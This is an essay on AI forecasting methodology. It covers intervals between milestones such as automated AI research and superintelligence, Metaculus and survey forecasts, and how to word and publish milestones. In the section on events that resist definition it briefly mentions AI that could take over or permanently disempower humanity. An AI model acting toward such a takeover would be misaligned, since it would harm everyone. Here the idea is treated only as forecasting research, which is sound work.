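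Later models also measure the gap between milestones differently. Epoch AI's GATE model kept the step from 20% to 100% of tasks, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), but the AI Futures Project's own model replaced it with coding ability and research taste. METR's February model has no fixed starting point. Its "automation velocity" parameter sets how much software must improve for AI to go from doing 50% of AI research tasks to doing 73%. METR assumed a factor between about 4.5 and 67. If software improves fivefold each year and nothing speeds up, that takes between 11 months and two and a half years. The 2032 date is for 99% of AI research and development, a narrower milestone than Davidson's 100% of all cognitive work.

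METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now also provides evidence about the feedback that Davidson could only assume. The AI Futures Project derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from this assessment, which by Davidson's formula means that AI does between 16% and 41% of the research work. The true share would be higher if the speed-up came entirely from better algorithms, because the algorithmic gains would then have to make up for growth in computing power that AI did not speed up.

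That would put Anthropic close to the start of Davidson's interval, at least for research. His median for going from 20% to 100% of research tasks in software and hardware was 4.3 years, so a company that passed 20% in late 2026 would finish in early 2031. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, a roughly similar milestone, in 2027. Davidson's newer, simpler model also forecasts much faster progress than his old one. Lifland and colleagues report that it reaches superintelligence in about a year if better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. Cotra, a researcher at METR, reaches a similar figure by assuming that the recent acceleration compounds.

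The size of the feedback is still in dispute. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other laboratories. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and Davidson's formula would give a share of 8 to 23%. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, using a formula in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45. Under this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and making it twice as fast requires doubling the computing power too.

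Even an exact figure for the current speed of progress would not be enough to calculate the time between two milestones, because nobody has measured the distance between them. A company might be moving through Davidson's gap at twice the old pace and still not know whether the gap is a factor of 100 or a factor of 100,000.

### Asking forecasters for the interval

Metaculus asks its users how long the wait will be instead of modelling it. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) covers the time from the first "weakly general" system, which has to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, to the first superintelligent AI. An older question has the same starting point but ends with a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that only answers questions.

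| Forecast made | Interval ends with | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Superintelligent AI | 42 months | 12 to 142 months |
| Mid-2025 | Superintelligent AI | 30 months | 8 to 120 months |
| Late October 2025 | Superintelligent AI | 33 months | |
| Early 2025 | Superintelligent oracle | 19 months | 5 to 98 months |
| Late October 2025 | Superintelligent oracle | 22 months | 5 to 159 months |

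The interval to an oracle is about a year shorter than the interval to superintelligent AI, as it should be if any superintelligent AI could also answer questions. The forecasts are also very wide. In mid-2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 12% chance that superintelligent AI would come more than 50 years after the weakly general system. The upper end of the oracle forecast rose by five years during 2025, while the median rose by three months and the number of forecasters grew from 233 to 240. A few people changing their minds about the far future could have raised the upper end that much.

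On the day in late October when the oracle interval stood at 22.4 months, Metaculus's median date for the weakly general system was 27 September 2027. Adding the two gives August 2029, and using the interval for superintelligent AI instead gives June 2030. Neither sum is a median date for superintelligence. The sum is right only if forecasters who expect the weakly general system early also expect a short interval, and otherwise the true median could be later. The groups of forecasters also differed, with about 1,700 people forecasting the date and 332 and 240 forecasting the intervals. Those who answered the interval questions may well take superintelligence more seriously than the rest.

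The choice of starting milestone can also make the interval negative. A company might build something close to superintelligence before anyone runs the old game and the other tests that Metaculus requires for "weakly general" AI. But the scale on Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) begins at about one day, so forecasters who expected the tests to lag behind could only choose the shortest wait available. In early 2025 they put 3% of the probability below one day.

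### What would follow if AI matched human researchers

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a related question in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability that progress would become three times as fast, rather than a number of months. They answered first without any assumption, then assuming that AI had reached various levels of research ability.

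"Three times as fast" meant that effective compute had to grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR defined growth in effective compute as the extra computing power that a team using the older model's algorithms would have needed to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt. Since no single test can compare very weak and very strong models, a hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether two models were equally good, mainly by their economic value.

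The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that AI did better than human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. METR concluded that AI performing this well would settle most of the disagreement between the groups.

The medians also suggest how likely participants thought such an AI was. A superforecaster who held both median views must have thought it at most 44% likely, because a higher chance multiplied by 18% would exceed 8%. An expert who held both median views must have thought the result either almost certain or almost irrelevant to the speed of progress. These inferences are rough because the two medians may come from different people.

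The deadline probably lowered all these answers. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so almost no time could pass between AI matching researchers and progress speeding up. If progress continued at the old pace throughout 2027, it would have to be five times as fast in 2028 to fit six years of progress into two. Someone who expected progress to speed up 18 months after AI matched researchers would have had to answer "no". Even if progress in 2027 matched Anthropic's recent pace of 1.9 times the old rate, it would have to reach 4.1 times the old rate in 2028, assuming that METR's measurement at Anthropic is comparable with the definition in the pilot.

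The groups also disagreed about other assumptions. Experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. METR also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when asked to suppose that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but a gap remained. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

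The exact figures mean little, because there were 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. But the two groups largely agreed on how automated research would affect the speed of AI progress and disagreed on how faster progress would affect the world, so an interval estimated by one group could be useful to the other for the first step but not for the next.

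### When one forecaster's interval fits another's date

Adding one forecaster's interval to another's date is reasonable only if both mean the same starting event. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that people with the earliest dates for "AGI" tend to mean a milder version of it, which makes the wait for superintelligence look longer. Suppose Ana expects AGI in 2027, meaning an AI that can handle most office tasks with some supervision, and superintelligence ten years later. Ben expects AGI in 2031, meaning an AI that beats top experts at everything, and superintelligence six months later. Adding Ben's interval to Ana's date puts superintelligence in mid-2027, about ten years before Ana expects it and four years before Ben does.

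Agreeing on the definition isn't enough, because the beliefs that produce a date usually affect the interval too. Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates that at this pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The slower pace delays the start by most of a year and lengthens the interval by more than half, so moving the start while keeping the one-year interval would give too early a date for superintelligence.

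Forecasters who agree about AI's abilities today can still give dates 20 months apart if they disagree about how quickly its research taste will improve. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's November model by splitting research taste into two parts. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which an AI can practise because it can check the outcome. The second is judging whether the measure being improved reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's taste improves by three standard deviations (a measure of how far it stands above typical researchers) for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both parts improve at that rate, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second part improves by 0.5 standard deviations instead, TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

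Intervals transfer especially badly when the later milestone needs something beyond better software:

- Robots and factories: Cotra describes a "fast" view, on which AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and a "slow" view, on which the loop also needs machines that build chips and the rest of the supply chain, so it takes years. Both views could have the same date for automated science.
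- Adoption: Davidson's interval is between two levels of ability and leaves out deployment. He expected the time from AI *actually* adding $10 trillion a year to the world economy to AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than the model implied, and possibly negative, because businesses might still be slow to use AI when it became dangerous.
- Regulation: Davidson also made no allowance for an unusually large effort to slow AI down. A forecaster who thinks governments will react to the earlier milestone should expect a longer wait for the later one, by an amount that depends on politics.

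In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 at the latest. The short interval depends on the belief that automated research will compress a great deal of progress into one year. As with SAR and TED-AI, someone can accept Patel's date for AI research without accepting the interval.

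The safest intervals to transfer from one forecast to another are those that have little to do with AI progress, but few of the intervals that matter for AI forecasts are like this. For example, if a law made companies wait a year for a licence before selling a new system, that year would apply to a forecast of 2028 as much as to one of 2040.

### What the order of milestones shows when the interval is unknown

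Even without a good estimate of the interval between two milestones, their order limits the possible dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, for example, reported dates of 2043 and 2068 for AI systems that can together do 90% and 99% of human tasks. They did not ask about 95%, but a consistent answer from the same people would have to lie between those dates. These limits are certain, though rather wide, but choosing the midpoint would mean guessing how difficulty increases.

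A forecast of the interval can supply the missing upper limit on the second milestone's median date, even if nobody knows how the interval and the first milestone's date are related. In late October 2025, Metaculus forecasts gave a 25% chance that the weakly general system would arrive after May 2031, and a 25% chance that the wait for a superintelligent oracle would be longer than 159 months. At worst, these two delays never occur together, so there is a 50% chance of one or the other. Otherwise, the oracle arrives by August 2044, 159 months after May 2031, so its median date can't be later than that. By the rule of order, it also can't be earlier than September 2027, the median for the weakly general system. If the same people had made both forecasts, they could consistently give any median between those two dates, a range of almost 17 years. Adding the median interval to the weakly general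 system's median date gives August 2029, which is only one of the possible medians.

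## How to state a milestone when publishing a forecast

To estimate when one milestone will follow another, a reader needs the wording of both and several points on each forecaster's distribution. Most published forecasts leave some of this out, although it usually fits in a short paragraph. The table lists eleven things to state, with a reason for each.

| What to state | Why |
|---|---|
| The full wording of the question, with any instructions | Sarma and colleagues attached another survey's definition to AI Impacts' dates |
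| Whom the AI has to match or beat | One expert whom Müller and Bostrom invited could not say what "a typical human" was |
| Which tasks count, and what share of them | Going from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the wait that Gruetzemacher's respondents expected |
| Any limit on cost | The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI may cost five times as much as human workers, while AI Impacts' machines must be cheaper |
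| Feasibility or adoption | Readers who mistake 2116 for an adoption date will think researchers expect machines to take 70 years to spread |
| Who decides that the milestone has arrived | Judges may need years to agree about a system that already exists |
| The statistic, such as the median or the most likely year | Mixing statistics can make a delay of one to two and a half years look like nine |
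| At least two points on the distribution | In August 2026 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 10% dates were five months apart and their 90% dates about 40 years apart |
| The chance that the milestone never arrives | Leaving out a 20% chance of no agreement this century moves the expert panel's median from about 2057 to 2050 |
| Assumptions, such as no deliberate slowdown | Readers could not tell whether the AI Futures Project's early forecasts allowed for one |
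| The day of the forecast | Metaculus's median for a general system moved more than two years earlier within a few months of 2026 |

For a survey, the full wording includes the questions that came before, which may have made AI Impacts' dates for all occupations later.

Sarma and colleagues also call for standard question formats and resolution criteria, which would reduce framing effects and make dates from different platforms easier to compare. Forecasters would first have to agree on these standards, but they can state the eleven items in the table without such an agreement.

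A forecast's title should make the same claim as its text. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives a milestone, a statistic and an assumption in one sentence: without interventions to slow AI down, the median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028. But its title refers to AGI instead of superintelligence and gives a timeline of one year, although early 2028 was more than a year away when the post appeared on 13 November. Someone who quotes only the title will report a different milestone, an earlier date and no assumption. Metaculus moderators check that a question's headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than its resolution criteria, and forecasters could check their titles in the same way.

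### Giving a range instead of a year

People often describe their timelines as a number of years. As Koby Lewis points out in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, they rarely say which statistic they mean. "My median is late 2028" names the statistic and gives a date that doesn't depend on when the forecast was made. Metaculus also asks for absolute dates in its questions, because many stay open for a decade or more and later readers may not know when "the next 100 years" began.

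Even a well-labelled median conveys little about a very wide distribution, and Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that forecasts should be wide. One reason is that well-informed people disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that the others are almost certainly wrong, although they are about as likely to be right. The other reason is that the best-known forecasters' own distributions are wide. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away.

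Ord's argument from disagreement is weaker for forecasters who have evidence that others lack. METR's staff saw internal data at Anthropic that the company later redacted, so they could reasonably be more confident than outsiders about how fast the company was progressing. The argument is also weaker if the people who disagree are forecasting different milestones, because some of the spread then comes from their definitions. Ord avoids this problem by suggesting a mixture of three forecasts that use the same wording for the milestone. In *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time, and their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Since they shared a milestone, most of that gap is a disagreement about AI.

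A range also gives planners more information. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts by US presidential term, with a 28% chance that it arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in later terms. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared for outcomes to which Kokotajlo gave a 65% chance. Ord also worries that when a named year passes without incident, the public will dismiss everyone who mentioned it. Ord writes that most people hear a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

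Adamczewski suggests three summaries of the merged results of AI Impacts' survey. The longest includes the spread of opinion, with the middle half of the experts putting the chance that full automation will be feasible by 2103 between 25% and 100%. The middle one is that the automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. The shortest is that "full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103."

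The middle version is best for most purposes because it gives a number with each probability word. In the shortest version, "most likely" means 60%, but a reader could easily take it to mean 90%. Ord thinks some officials will respond to uncertainty by choosing whichever plausible date they prefer, and a range without probabilities makes that easier.

Forecasters who use several milestones and methods need a table of their dates. After newspapers confused its dates, the AI Futures Project published a table that separates three things: the milestone, the statistic (the most likely year, the median, or the date from one run of the model with median settings) and the source. The sources are the authors' overall judgement, two versions of their April 2025 model, and the model from December 2025. Readers can then compare dates for the same milestone and statistic. The project also often quotes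 the sentence it converted into an older median, so readers can check the conversion. Such a table is too big for a news story, so the project still has to choose one figure to put first.

### Precise wordings and loose ones

A milestone can be stated completely and still be badly chosen. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) describes two ways to deal with a vague concept and thinks neither is great. Forecasters can accept that each of them has a slightly different event in mind, or someone can put a lot of work into a precise definition. Misha Yagudin, a forecaster who helped with the essay, knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI".

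Loosely worded forecasts are hard to settle, even when their terms are far less vague than "AGI". Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the wording left open what counted as a restaurant or as "regularly" selling something. The two sides needed an arbiter, who also had to make the terms more precise.

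Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting: a question is too vague if even someone who could see the future couldn't say whether the event had happened. Most AGI forecasts fail this test. One failure the guidelines list is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators", since it isn't clear how anyone would tell.

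Precise criteria fail in other ways, which people building a shared vocabulary for AI forecasts have catalogued. Lagerros and Goldhaber (2019), in *Dictionary*, collected standard definitions of AI terms, and the project's *Best practices for question writing* lists these failures among others:

- Events that fit the letter of the question but miss its point: if the US government took over Ford to rescue its car business, a question on whether a government will nationalise an AI lab might resolve as Yes, because Ford has a self-driving research division.
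- Causes that have nothing to do with the subject: the date of an AI that plays *Angry Birds* better than people depends mostly on whether anyone with enough money and skill bothers to build one, as with Metaculus's test on *Montezuma's Revenge*.
- Badly chosen thresholds: if AI has to be able to do 100% of jobs, the date depends on the oddest job in the economy, such as underwater basket weaving, and it could be much later than the date for 99.999%.

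Criteria also become outdated. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that test questions leak into training data. A question that stays open for 20 years will probably outlast any benchmark it names, as Metaculus's questions outlasted the Loebner Prize. Sempere's group once defined a "leading lab" as one that had trained a model in the previous two years with at least 1% of the computing power used in the largest training run up to then. This works only while someone collects reliable figures on training runs.

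New technology can also change the work that a definition describes. Sempere expects that a company automating restaurants would design a new menu and a new kind of meal to suit machines, rather than copy existing restaurants. Similarly, portable music players gave people a new way to hear music without automating concert halls. A forecast about the share of today's jobs that AI can do could therefore miss a large change in how people work.

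Making a question more precise can also make it less relevant. In its guidance, Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and suggests asking for the country's future score in the Freedom in the World report instead. Anyone can look up that score, but it could fall a long way without a collapse, and a country could collapse economically before its score changed much.

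How much a substitute measure matters depends on how much it can differ from the real event. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it is fine to settle a question about a presidential election from credible media reports, because they nearly always match the result. A forecaster can test an AI milestone by looking for cases where it is met without the event people care about, or where the event happens without the milestone being met. Metaculus's definition of a general AI system does badly on both counts. Its tests include assembling a model car, so a system could have the abilities people care about and still fail, and they include no long projects, so a system could pass without those abilities.

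### Events that resist definition

The strongest objection to precise wording is that there is none for the events that matter most. Ord wants to know how long people have left to make AI safe or pause its development, and defines transformative AI with that deadline in mind. Ord's examples are AI that could take over if its goals were bad, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the speed of technological progress. When a reader complained that these milestones are vague and differ from one another, Ord agreed but replied that a precise substitute would not serve the same purpose. If the milestone were AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, someone would still have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline. The date could also depend on a few jobs that people keep for legal or personal reasons, even though those jobs have no bearing on the danger.

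A loosely defined milestone still needs consistent wording, though Ord is right that a precise date for the wrong event is of little use to a planner. Ord introduces the threshold with "or", so any one of the examples is enough. But the distribution with a median of 2038 is for AI that could take over *and* is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. AI that meets both conditions also meets the "or" version, so the "or" version can't come later and might come years earlier. Stating which examples have to be true would fix this without making the milestone precise.

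Cotra calls "superintelligence" a slippery term and suggests measuring AI's effects on the world instead. For example, one could measure how many years humans would have needed, at their old pace, to make one calendar year's progress in fields like batteries, materials and robotics. This is closer to what people care about than a test score, but it would give a late warning, and experts would have to estimate the old pace.

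For some events, even clear wording doesn't help. Sempere points out that questions about AI permanently disempowering humanity would be settled only when it was too late. Scoring also rewards forecasters for answering "no" to questions about extreme outcomes, because they gain nothing from correctly predicting the end of the world, and a prize is worth less in a future of unimaginable wealth. A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event, and a question that assumes nobody takes precautions can't be settled if people then take them.

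### Three remedies and what they cost

Where no test exists for a milestone, people can judge whether it has been reached. *Long list of AI questions* assigns many of its questions to a "resolution council", a group that would give a subjective verdict. A council can also consider whether a laboratory *could* pass a test that none has attempted, such as an Atari game that no laboratory wants to work on. But judging takes time, and Metaculus rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle.

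When a milestone depends on someone's judgment, forecasters must also predict that judgment. Metaculus's checklist discourages questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vaguer wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists has this weakness, and so do markets on AGI announcements, including Metaculus's own. Metaculus also assumes that a question concerns the true answer rather than what a named source will report, unless the writer stresses otherwise. The institute's current AGI question, however, is decided by the panel's verdict.

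Another remedy is to use several overlapping milestones. Sempere recommends the approach in *Future Indices*, a report from the think tank CSET, of combining several imperfect questions into one index. The index captures a fuzzy concept better than any single question, but it costs more, and forecasters can get bored answering near-identical questions. An index also doesn't correspond to a single event, so it is better for tracking a trend than for giving a date.

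The milestones can also form a sequence. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters find out quickly how accurate they are. They cite an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but only the experts had improved by the second year. They write that how to turn short-term accuracy into weights for long-range forecasts is still an open problem.

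Near-term milestones may also do little to settle long-term disagreements. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, two groups who disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe looked for questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer. One of the best, due to resolve in 2030, would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. If every question closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving the gap would take 14 questions. Few questions would be as good, and their answers would give overlapping information. A sequence of milestones also depends on the links between them. Tadepalli discusses one disputed link, between automated AI research and expert-level AI in every field.

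Linked milestones are easier to justify when each matters for a different decision. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. Officials worried about AI-designed pathogens need the date when a capability first exists, while those planning retraining programmes can watch for measurable effects on jobs. A single "AGI" date would mislead at least one of these groups.

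The third remedy is to update the criteria as they age. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question is open, because forecasters have already answered the old version. Administrators usually note any change in the question itself. Metaculus' *Question template* has an optional change log with a date, a name and a summary. Readers can see from the log that the question changed, but not how far the forecast would have moved without the change.

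### Changing a definition without breaking the series

The first step is to give each definition its own name. The AI Forecasting Dictionary's *Guidelines* use version numbers, as software does. A forecaster adds a tag such as "ai-dict-v1.3" to a forecast and marks any term used in a non-standard sense with "^". A tag without a number refers to the latest stable version, so its meaning can change after the forecast. The project's *Open Problems* page suggests numbering the senses of AGI, or writing the thresholds into the name. "HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000)" would mean AI that outperforms the median employee in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. The name is unwieldy, but it would stop two surveys from using "HLMI" for different things.

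The second step is to forecast the old and new wordings together for a time, preferably with the same people. Suppose a panel gives these hypothetical medians:

| Forecast made | Old wording | New, easier wording |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 2037 | 2034 |
| January 2028 | 2035 | 2033 |

If the panel had switched wordings between the two surveys without an overlap, its date would have moved from 2037 to 2033, and readers would have thought its members had become four years more optimistic. The overlap shows that opinion moved by only one or two years and that the new definition accounts for the rest.

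Two rounds are better than one because the gap between wordings can change. In the example, it shrinks from three years to two, but the wait under the old wording stays about 1.4 times as long as under the new one. Someone who subtracted three years from every date in the old series would get the 2028 date wrong. AI Impacts' dates for all tasks and all occupations followed a similar pattern between 2022 and 2023.

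Asking both wordings during the overlap doubles the number of questions, so the overlap should be temporary. It also needs more people than the 49 whom Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked using the original AI Impacts wording. If the old question can no longer be settled, for example because it depends on an abandoned benchmark, the overlap should start while that question still makes sense to forecasters. If there was no overlap, the publisher can leave a visible break in the graph instead of joining the two series.

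### Rewriting a headline

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" could be a headline about the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey. A full statement would be:

> Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means an AI system on the market that outperforms a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues, by 2025 standards. It must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert sees a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Including the chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100, the probabilities are roughly 20%,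 40% and 60%. The forecast does not assume that AI development continues without a deliberate slowdown.

The last three percentages are approximate because they come from multiplying two medians. The original headline is both vague and wrong. "Expect" suggests the experts thought the panel would probably have agreed by 2050, but they gave that only a 40% chance. An editor with room for one line could print "Experts see 40% chance they will agree by 2050 that AI beats top office workers", and put the rest in the first paragraph.
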